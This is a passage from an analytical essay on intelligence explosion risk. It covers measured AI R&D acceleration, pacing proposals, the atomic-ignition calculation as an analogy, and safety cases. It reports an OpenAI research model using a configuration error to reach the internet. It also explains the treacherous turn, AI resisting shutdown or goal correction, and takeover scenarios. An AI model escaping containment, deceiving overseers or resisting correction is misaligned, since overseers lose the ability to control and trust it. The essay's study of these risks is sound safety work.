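Its force depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a common simplification from economics in which labour and experiment compute matter equally. If compute is fixed, progress then rises with the square root of labour, so a hundred times as much labour makes research ten times as fast. Fixed compute never blocks progress in this model, but it can keep progress from accelerating, because the square root halves λ. With the invented values used earlier, r falls from 1.1 to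 0.8 and the explosion fizzles. This calculation shows how sensitive the result is, but it would be too pessimistic for Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, which already refers to thinking effort alone.

A stricter version of the objection is that some experiments have no substitute. If nobody can predict how a method will behave at the largest scale, somebody must run it at that scale to find out, and more thinking beforehand helps only up to a point.

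One reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments because they choose more informative tests and make fewer coding mistakes. Another is that more efficient software allows more experiments on the same chips. If training a model of a given ability takes half the compute, a laboratory can run twice as many tests at that level of ability. This second reply is weaker for frontier experiments, which grow larger as the frontier advances.

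Growth in compute can also distort the estimates, because some methods help large models much more than small ones. Davidson's November essay gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text, improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and 4-fold in one a hundred thousand times larger. If a company discovers such a method and then buys many more chips, the measured efficiency gain includes the effect of the extra chips. A software explosion would add few chips, so past data would make one look more likely than it is.

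Davidson accepts this point but thinks the error is small, because companies probably compare new algorithms with others only a few months old, and compute grows little in that time. In his example of a one-year comparison, an apparent gain of about 3-fold shrinks to 2.5-fold when compute is held constant. That cuts the growth rate by roughly a fifth, which would lower a ratio of 1.2 to about 1. An error of this size may therefore matter, because the central estimate is so close to the threshold. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

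Some evidence suggests that software can advance the frontier without enormous growth in training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of training compute have usually been too high. But those figures exclude the experiments that led to the final training runs, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His account is therefore stronger evidence against the view that progress requires bigger training runs than against concerns about a shortage of experiments.

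How long experiments take is a separate problem from how many can be run. A three-month training run limits how often AI can produce a completely new model, though developers can improve an existing model in days or weeks by training it further. Slow experiments therefore set a minimum time for each generation. As in Solomonoff's example, such a minimum rules out a singularity but allows very rapid growth.

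### Would one project pull ahead?

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an intelligence explosion would be local, meaning that it would happen within a single project. Yudkowsky expected that it would. He thought one project might discover a few deep insights and build an AI that could improve its own design. That AI could then outgrow the rest of the world in weeks or less, without the wider economy having to improve at the same time. He cited human evolution as evidence, since our brains are only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's and built on a similar plan, yet the difference was enough to produce civilisation.

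Hanson thought growth would be spread across the economy. In his view, intelligence is mostly a large collection of particular skills and knowledge, and no single insight improves all of them. Any one project produces only a small share of the innovations it uses, and it buys, licenses or copies the rest. Competitors get its discoveries in the same ways, so they would advance along with it.

Hanson thought growth could be fast. He noted that the human economy's doubling time fell from hundreds of thousands of years among foragers to about a thousand years after farming began, and then to about fifteen years in the industrial era. Another change of that size would bring it down to weeks or months. He and Yudkowsky could both imagine the world changing within a year or two, but they disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else during that time.

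Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described the AI industry of 2026 very well. Modern AI needed vast amounts of data and hardware from a worldwide supply chain, which fits Hanson's picture better than that of a small team with a brilliant idea. Several companies have also stayed close to the frontier by adopting similar methods. But one general method has produced systems that are good at mathematics, programming and persuasion, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Given the three loops, both may be right at different times, since a software explosion could stay inside one company but an industrial one could not.

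### What researchers measured in 2026

The most detailed evidence about a real feedback loop comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

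The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that recent unreleased models helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

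METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80 per cent estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

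The tests mostly consist of well-specified tasks, many of which are now too easy to separate the best models. Measured progress also depends on the choice of scale. In Ord's example, chess computers improve linearly when measured by rating but exponentially when measured by odds of winning. A doubled pace on an index is therefore hard to translate into a value of r.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that a doubling in the pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally supplies half of it, and compute does not speed up, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Because experiments are also an input, Cotra squares this to get a four- to nine-fold speed-up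 in labour, then raises it to about ten-fold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve-fold. METR researcher Thomas Kwa is more cautious. Starting from Anthropic's figure that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagreed even with that estimate.

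Cotra's reasoning also bears on whether the loop will accelerate. As ideas get harder to find, AI labour must keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. If Anthropic maintains a doubled pace for another year without faster growth in compute, its AI will have kept up with diminishing returns that year. A rise to three or four times the old pace would be much stronger evidence for an explosion. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

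Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 may have come from reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In a post added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's assessment came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) notes that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause and reasoning models were the likely one. Anthropic's scores show no such jump in 2024, so the company may have made the same advance a year later. Epoch AI likewise found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, seemingly because of reasoning models.

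This explanation accounts well for the timing and for the lower figure across all developers. It conflicts with METR's judgement that AI assistance is now the main cause, and most of the evidence that might decide between the two is redacted. If a change in training method is the cause, the pace should jump once and then hold steady, whereas a feedback loop from AI assistance could keep raising it.

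In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in late November, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI was doing a growing share of the work while the remaining problems became harder, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The situation may also have changed between the two statements.

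As Cotra describes it, Anthropic's formal threshold for this kind of acceleration is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought the observed pace had already met the threshold. The measured speed-up is 1.9, with a confidence interval that extends well to either side of 2, so the published figures are consistent with both positions.

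## What would make an intelligence explosion survivable?

Bostrom asks in *Superintelligence* (2014) how people could achieve a "controlled detonation", an intelligence explosion set up so that they survive it. Demolition engineers control an explosion by deciding beforehand where each charge goes and when it fires. They can't influence the building once it starts to fall, but it usually lands where they planned.

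Bostrom thinks people must act before an intelligence explosion because humanity's fate could afterwards depend on a machine that far surpassed it, as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. Humanity has the advantage of moving first, since people build the "seed AI", the early system that starts to improve itself, and choose its goals and when to begin. Correcting a mistake later would be much harder. An AI with almost any goal would achieve less of it if people switched the machine off or changed its goal, so a capable AI would have a reason to stop them.

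The starting conditions matter more if the takeoff is faster. People could adjust each system before it helped to build the next if the takeoff lasted ten years, but in a takeoff that lasted a week they would have to rely almost entirely on decisions they had already made.

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon similarly argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Control here means control over the AI's goals, so a controlled explosion could still be very fast. Muehlhauser and Salamon recommended that AI safety research get ahead of research on making AI more capable. Developers can do that by speeding up the safety work or slowing down the capabilities work.

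### What people would have to survive

A survivable intelligence explosion is one after which humanity still exists and can still steer its own future. The second condition rules out some outcomes in which nobody dies, such as a permanent dictatorship, run by a machine or a person, that keeps everyone fed and entertained.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) argues that the outcome depends on more than alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend. The paper describes ten kinds of "grand challenge", developments that would force people to make important and hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. It rejects the "all or nothing" view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that humanity permanently loses power if alignment fails and AI solves all the other problems if it succeeds.

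AI takeover comes first on their list. An AI could have goals that its developers did not intend and be capable enough to overpower humanity. Money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so an AI might overpower people to get them even if it hated no one, just as a farmer clears a forest to use the land.

Perfect alignment would not remove the danger of a human takeover, and could increase it. An AI that reliably obeys its owner would also obey an owner who wanted to seize a country. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders or desert. If AI systems did those jobs, a small group could rule without much cooperation from anyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to reduce this risk now by spreading data centres and the semiconductor supply chain across democratic countries, and by keeping frontier AI available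 to many parties.

Faster research would also produce new weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and weapons nobody has thought of yet. Wide access to advanced AI makes a takeover by one group harder, but it also gives more people the means to design a pathogen. A government could offer wide access to some abilities and restrict others, but it would have to keep deciding which are dangerous as new ones appear.

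Decisions could also arrive faster than institutions can make them. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the total cognitive labour of AI systems was growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. Once the two totals are similar, AI will account for nearly all the growth in their sum, and they expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Meetings, elections and court cases would not speed up to match. Their example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. Its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a month's delay would cover as much change as ten months do now.

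Progress would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow, such as drug development. That could favour attackers in some areas. An AI might find flaws in software within hours, while a new vaccine would still need months of human trials.

The rest of the list includes ways to lock in one group's values permanently, the treatment of digital minds, claims to resources in space, new competitive pressures and damage to people's ability to find out what is true. It also includes material abundance, which is mainly an opportunity, and a category for unknown challenges. Most of these would not kill anyone directly, but several could leave humanity unable to change course later.

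### Which problems can wait for superintelligence?

An aligned superintelligence could help with many of these challenges, so MacAskill and Moorhouse think people can concentrate on alignment and leave some of the other problems until later. Whether a problem can wait depends more on when it arises and when the chance to solve it disappears than on how difficult it is. For example, if only a superintelligence could invent a certain weapon, people today could do little to design a defence against it, and they would have better help by the time they needed one.

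Other problems would arise before there was a superintelligence to help solve them. For example, AI well short of superintelligence might help someone make a bioweapon. Alignment also has to be solved beforehand, because people could not trust a misaligned system to correct its own goals.

Some opportunities would close before the help arrived. Nobody yet knows which company or country will lead, so most of them could gain from an agreement that the winner will share power with the losers. A clear winner would have much less reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this reason for acting early the "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing a society's rules without knowing their own place in it. They add that some reforms take years, so governments could not start and finish them during an explosion, and that early decisions set precedents.

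People could also arrange to get useful help from AI sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest building AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice before they are urgently needed, and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI. AI advice would be far more useful a year before the weapons arrive than a year after.

### No second attempt

Bostrom thought that humanity would probably get only one chance to solve the problem of control. Yudkowsky makes the same argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), where he writes of the "first critical try". This is the first time that developers run an AI capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. In steps, the argument is:

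1. An AI above some level of capability could overpower humanity.
2. If its goals were wrong, it would have a reason to do so, or at least to prevent people from correcting it.
3. Developers cannot observe how an AI behaves with that much power until one has it.
4. If they have made a serious mistake by then, nobody will be able to fix it.

Engineers usually learn from failure. Aircraft designers learned a great deal from crashes because investigators could study the wreckage and help them build better aircraft. A failed superintelligence might leave nobody alive to investigate what went wrong or build a better system.

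The first step is more plausible if one project pulls far ahead, as Yudkowsky expected in his debate with Hanson. If many companies had systems of similar strength, the other systems might restrain one whose goals were wrong. That protection would be weaker if the companies all trained their systems in similar ways, because the systems might share the same flaw.

Success on the first attempt would not be enough either. If each new system carried a 1 per cent risk of irreversible disaster, humanity would have about a 60 per cent chance of getting through fifty of them (0.99⁵⁰). Long-run survival would require the risk to fall with each system, perhaps because earlier systems helped to make later ones safe.

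The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered Yudkowsky in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people must succeed on the first critical try, but argued that researchers can learn beforehand by provoking failures in weaker systems and testing possible remedies. The developers of the first dangerous system would then have already seen many things go wrong in a long series of earlier systems.

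OpenAI had a failure of this kind in September 2026, when one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the changes the company made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. The company also introduced safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe.

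This supports Christiano, since a model got past its restrictions and the company could still stop, find the fault and repair it. But it also shows that such learning can be incomplete. OpenAI had already announced, on 18 August, a two-week pause in some of its training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published the same day, cites a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's response included securing research environments, but another model reached the internet about a month later.

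Lessons from weak systems may also not apply to strong ones. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with bad goals behaves well while it is weak because it expects people to correct it otherwise, and acts on its real goals only once they can no longer stop it. A long record of good behaviour would be poor evidence of good goals, since an honest AI and a patient dishonest one would produce the same record. Researchers could avoid this problem if they could read an AI's goals from its internal workings, but that would require much better tools than tests of behaviour.

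A fast takeoff weakens Christiano's reply even without deception, because the intermediate systems still exist but can be replaced before anyone has learned from them. Suppose researchers need six months to understand a failure and fix it. In Solomonoff's example, successive generations last two years, one year, six months and then three months. The researchers can finish studying each of the first three systems by the time its successor arrives, but they are only halfway through the fourth when the fifth appears. If generations then continue to last three months and each doubles the AI's speed, every system is a quarter as fast as the newest one by the time researchers finish studying it.

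AI could also speed up safety research. If it did so as much as it sped up AI development, six months of safety work would shrink along with the time between generations of AI, and researchers would keep up. Developers can often measure a gain in capability with a test score, but it is harder to check whether an AI has become more trustworthy. They would also have to trust the AI that did the checking. Companies can avoid relying on this speedup by waiting between systems, which gives researchers back the time that a fast takeoff removes.

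### Buying time

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed in a country or worldwide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that companies must slow capability growth so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Slowing down doesn't solve any technical problem by itself, so it helps only if developers use the extra time well.

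Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy. He adds that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have used the same chips for later stages of training anyway.

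The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that models how AI might develop, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of its length. Eli Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the estimate assumes other research and development continues. Researchers can still run experiments, find better training methods and improve existing models during the delay. The January run can therefore start from better methods than a November run would have used, which recovers most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay’s effect.

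If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic also lost little of its research lead by delaying, although its next product may reach customers weeks later. The delay would then show less restraint than Amodei suggests. But the estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks of better security could still be valuable if they prevented someone from stealing the next model, even if that model arrived almost on schedule.

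A waiting period acts on the feedback loop more directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced its 14-day wait for new models as an experiment and that the wait could grow over time. Amodei proposes a legally required wait for the whole industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. As worded, the rule would still let the company use the new model for safety research immediately, giving that work a head start.

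Lifland gives these median delays for each measure:

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | AI fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | about 2 months |
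| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5–5 months |

The figures for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. All the estimates are highly uncertain. The delays are fairly short partly because developers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so research slows but doesn't stop.

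Such a wait has more effect as the takeoff speeds up. When a generation takes six months, a 14-day wait lengthens it by about 8 per cent. If AI cut a generation to two weeks, the same wait would double it, and if AI cut it to one day, the wait would make it fifteen times as long. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four.

That limit depends on what counts as a new model. Amodei's rule would apply only to a model with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might make twenty small improvements, none significant alone, and use each one immediately to find the next. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait. They would still need a reliable measure of capability, and a way to tell capabilities research from safety research when the same training method can serve both.

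How much time people need depends mostly on how hard alignment is. Amodei believes that careful choices can make the risks "very small", and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and doubts that researchers are a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. His organisation wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the organisation proposed that the world delay superintelligence until 2040. A few extra months at the right moment could make a real difference if Amodei is right, but even a 90-day wait would provide only a small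 part of the time needed if Lifland is.

Companies are unlikely to provide years of delay on their own. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown. In early September, after the first temporary slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

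## Could developers calculate the danger in advance, as the atomic scientists did?

Slowing down gives developers time to check whether their next system is safe, but they also need a way to check. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had a similar problem. For a while, some of them feared that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They couldn't test this by experiment, because the experiment might have killed everyone, so they had to calculate whether it could happen.

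### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller led a group that studied whether a fission bomb could set off a larger explosion by fusion, in which light nuclei join together and release energy. Teller noticed that the bomb would be hotter than anything before it on Earth, and might be hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in seawater. If each region of burning air ignited the next, the fire would spread around the world. Ord points out that, if so, a single secret test could have destroyed humanity, whether it was German or American.

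Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday there, about the danger. (Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943, a year later than Ord does.) Compton later wrote that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The group immediately did more calculations. Hans Bethe, who had worked out the main fusion reactions in the sun, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures, and Teller soon became convinced that a runaway fire was impossible.

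By the time of the Trinity test in July 1945, the idea that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere had become a joke. Enrico Fermi took bets on whether the explosion would wipe out all life on Earth, although according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists already knew that it could not ignite the atmosphere. Still, when the flash lasted longer than James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, had expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire.

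### Why the air does not burn

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the physical argument in report LA-602, dated August 1946. That was a year after Trinity, so their reasoning may differ in places from the wartime calculations.

When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release fast particles that heat the surrounding air. Much of this heat passes to electrons, which lose it as radiation when they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes instead of keeping the region hot. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it. The outcome therefore depends on whether the ratio of these two rates is above or below 1, as with the multiplication factor in a reactor.

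Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic case, two nuclei reacted whenever they came close enough to touch, and every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy from an especially dangerous reaction. Energy losses still exceeded energy gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter and reached a low of about 1.6 at a little over 10 MeV. That is more than a hundred billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the sun.

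No bomb then planned could have heated enough air to the temperature at which the margin was only 1.6. The fire would have had to start in a region about 57 metres in radius, because fast particles would have escaped from a smaller one before heating it. Even if all the energy had gone into the air, heating that much of it would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium, whereas the Hiroshima bomb split about one kilogram. The physicists expected at most 1 per cent of the energy to go into the air.

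A larger fire would also have lost energy because radiation crossing a wide region of hot air collides with electrons and carries away some of their energy. This is the reverse of the effect for which Compton had won the Nobel Prize.

Bethe (2020), in an article the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reposted after his death, reached the same conclusion by comparing the bomb with stars. Nuclear reactions would be less frequent in the material around a bomb than in a star, where they are already extremely slow. The sun would take several million years to use up its carbon if the reactions did not replace it.

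The report ended less confidently than it began. It allowed for a "distant" chance that "some other less simple mode of burning" could sustain itself, and warned that even a fire that stopped after a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. It called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore laboratory, ruled out a spreading explosion in either the air or the oceans. They found that it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons to ignite even an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as the real ones.

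### Was there ever a "three in a million" limit?

In a popular version of the story, Compton decided to continue the project only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in a Sunday newspaper supplement, published after an interview with Compton. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's quotations match his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood Compton, and wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

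Bethe was right about the physics. Nitrogen either can sustain a fire or it can't, and no dice are involved. But the scientists could still have made a mistake, and their confidence in the argument was a matter of probability. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. (Teller was arguing that the hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to stress the contrast.)

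Suppose the physicists were 99 per cent sure that their argument contained no serious mistake, and that the chance of ignition was one in a hundred if it did contain one. Even if a correct argument ruled out ignition completely, the total risk would be one in 10,000, more than thirty times Buck's limit. When the calculated risk is this small, the quality of the checking can matter more than the calculated figure.

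### How good was the checking?

Ord credits the scientists with taking Teller's worry seriously, but thinks they checked it under poor conditions. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review. The scientists wanted their country to have the bomb, which gave them a motive to find it safe. Ord also doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of its physicists, had the right to decide for everyone else that the checking was thorough enough. He suggests that the project could have appointed a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, and another group to analyse the problem independently.

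His evidence that excellent physicists can get such things wrong is Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. Scientists at Los Alamos expected lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion and lithium-7 to do nothing, so they removed much of the lithium-7. The lithium-7 that remained supplied more energy than the lithium-6. The bomb yielded about three times the 5 megatons they had predicted, and more than a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout spread over a much larger area than planned. Later American hydrogen bombs used lithium-7 as their main ingredient.

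Ord writes that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1 per cent. The Bravo team spent much longer on their calculation and knew more about fusion, yet they still made a major error.

The ignition calculation was less fragile than the one for Bravo. At Bravo the scientists had to predict the actual yield, so an error in either direction would have made them wrong. The ignition calculation only had to show that losses exceeded gains, and the scientists who did it had exaggerated the gains. But exaggerating the reactions scientists know about gives limited protection against one they have mistakenly dismissed, as happened at Bravo. I therefore see Bravo as a reason to want independent checks, not as a sign that the ignition argument was weak.

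### Why one bomb went untested

The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having exploded one of that design before. The bomb tested at Trinity, like the one dropped on Nagasaki, used plutonium.

The physicists could accept this because they understood the uranium design well. It was a gun-type bomb, which fired one piece of uranium at another, and Ord rates it as easy to design compared with the rest of the programme. Experiments had already shown how uranium behaved near and just beyond the critical point. A test would also have used up the weapon. Separating the uranium took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, and by July 1945 there was only enough for about one bomb.

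Plutonium from a reactor gives off too many stray neutrons for a gun-type bomb. The chain reaction would start before the pieces of plutonium had fully come together, and the bomb would fizzle. Scientists at Los Alamos instead had to surround a ball of plutonium with explosives and squeeze it evenly from all sides. Nobody was sure this would work, so they tested the design in the desert first.

The physicists could skip testing the uranium bomb because they had a good theory of its design and a failure would have been embarrassing but survivable. The United States would have lost a great deal of expensive uranium and perhaps handed it to Japan.

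AI developers are more like the plutonium group. They can't predict a model's behavior from its design, so they have to run it to find out. But a full test of a system powerful enough to overpower humanity would itself be the "first critical try". For that system, they would need something like the ignition calculation, which settled a question too dangerous to test.

### A Compton constant for AI

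*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a partial measure of the danger, the "Compton constant", which is the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. The paper studies scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. In a nested version, weaker AI systems help people supervise stronger ones. The paper models oversight as a contest between overseer and AI, and suggests that researchers could estimate the constant by measuring the odds in this contest in realistic settings.

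The paper calls the Compton story apocryphal and gives his figure as three in 100,000, ten times the number in Buck's article. It also points out that the constant would cover only one instance of oversight. Because such risks add up, developers would need to know both how large the risk was and how often they were taking it.

Companies also may not be using the safeguard that the constant would describe. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier lab using such oversight protocols in production.

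For now, anyone who wants a number must rely on expert opinion, which varies enormously. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance at 10 per cent or more. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave about a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent forecasting record, gave about 0.4 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups, whereas Teller changed his mind once he saw the calculations.

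This spread is dangerous even if the average estimate is sensible. Ord describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which anyone can act alone, so the person with the most optimistic estimate decides whether the action is taken. If five companies put the risk at 20, 10, 5, 2 and 0.1 per cent, the fifth may go ahead while the others hold back. The companies could instead pool their estimates and act on the median, here 5 per cent, but they would first have to agree to be bound by it.

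### Why nobody can write LA-602 for AI yet

The ignition problem was unusually easy to put limits on because it concerned one quantity, energy, and the forces involved were among the best understood in physics. When the physicists lacked a measurement, they could often use an upper limit instead. For example, they didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei fused, but they could base a pessimistic estimate on the size of a nucleus.

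Models of recursive self-improvement have no comparable ceiling. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) tries to derive limits by combining compute, data and energy into a single measure of "effective effort". Its equations include a factor that converts this effort into new capability. Once capability is high, each further doubling of it multiplies the factor by roughly 2^q. If q is 0, more capable systems convert effort no better, and if q is 1, the factor doubles every time. The paper accepts that q is useful only if data support it. Researchers have nothing like the size of a nucleus from which to work out how large q could be, and existing data come from systems far weaker than the ones in question.

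Even a firm limit on the speed of improvement would leave a harder problem, which is that an AI could improve slowly and still have goals its developers did not intend. To rule that out, developers would need a theory of how training determines what a model ends up trying to do, and no such theory exists.

### Safety cases

The safety case is the closest thing AI companies have to LA-602. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as an organised, defensible argument about using a system in one particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

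OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that structured safety documentation should come before any further frontier training by reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, and it now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

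Some of the September guidelines resemble Ord's suggestions for the Manhattan Project. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes a "dissent report" in which another member of staff looks for flaws in each safety case and independently assesses the risk. The training team has to respond, and then senior leaders review the case, each of whom can veto the training run. These checks are better than those the ignition calculation received, but the dissenter and the reviewers all work for the company that wants to train the model, so they can correct a colleague's mistake more easily than a bias they all share.

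A safety case also makes a weaker kind of claim than LA-602, which concluded that no bomb then planned could ignite the air, however anyone used it. OpenAI's cases depend on training methods, secure computing environments and monitoring all continuing to work. If someone discovers a security flaw that could invalidate a case, the guidelines call for a plan to pause the affected runs.

### Can testing do the same job?

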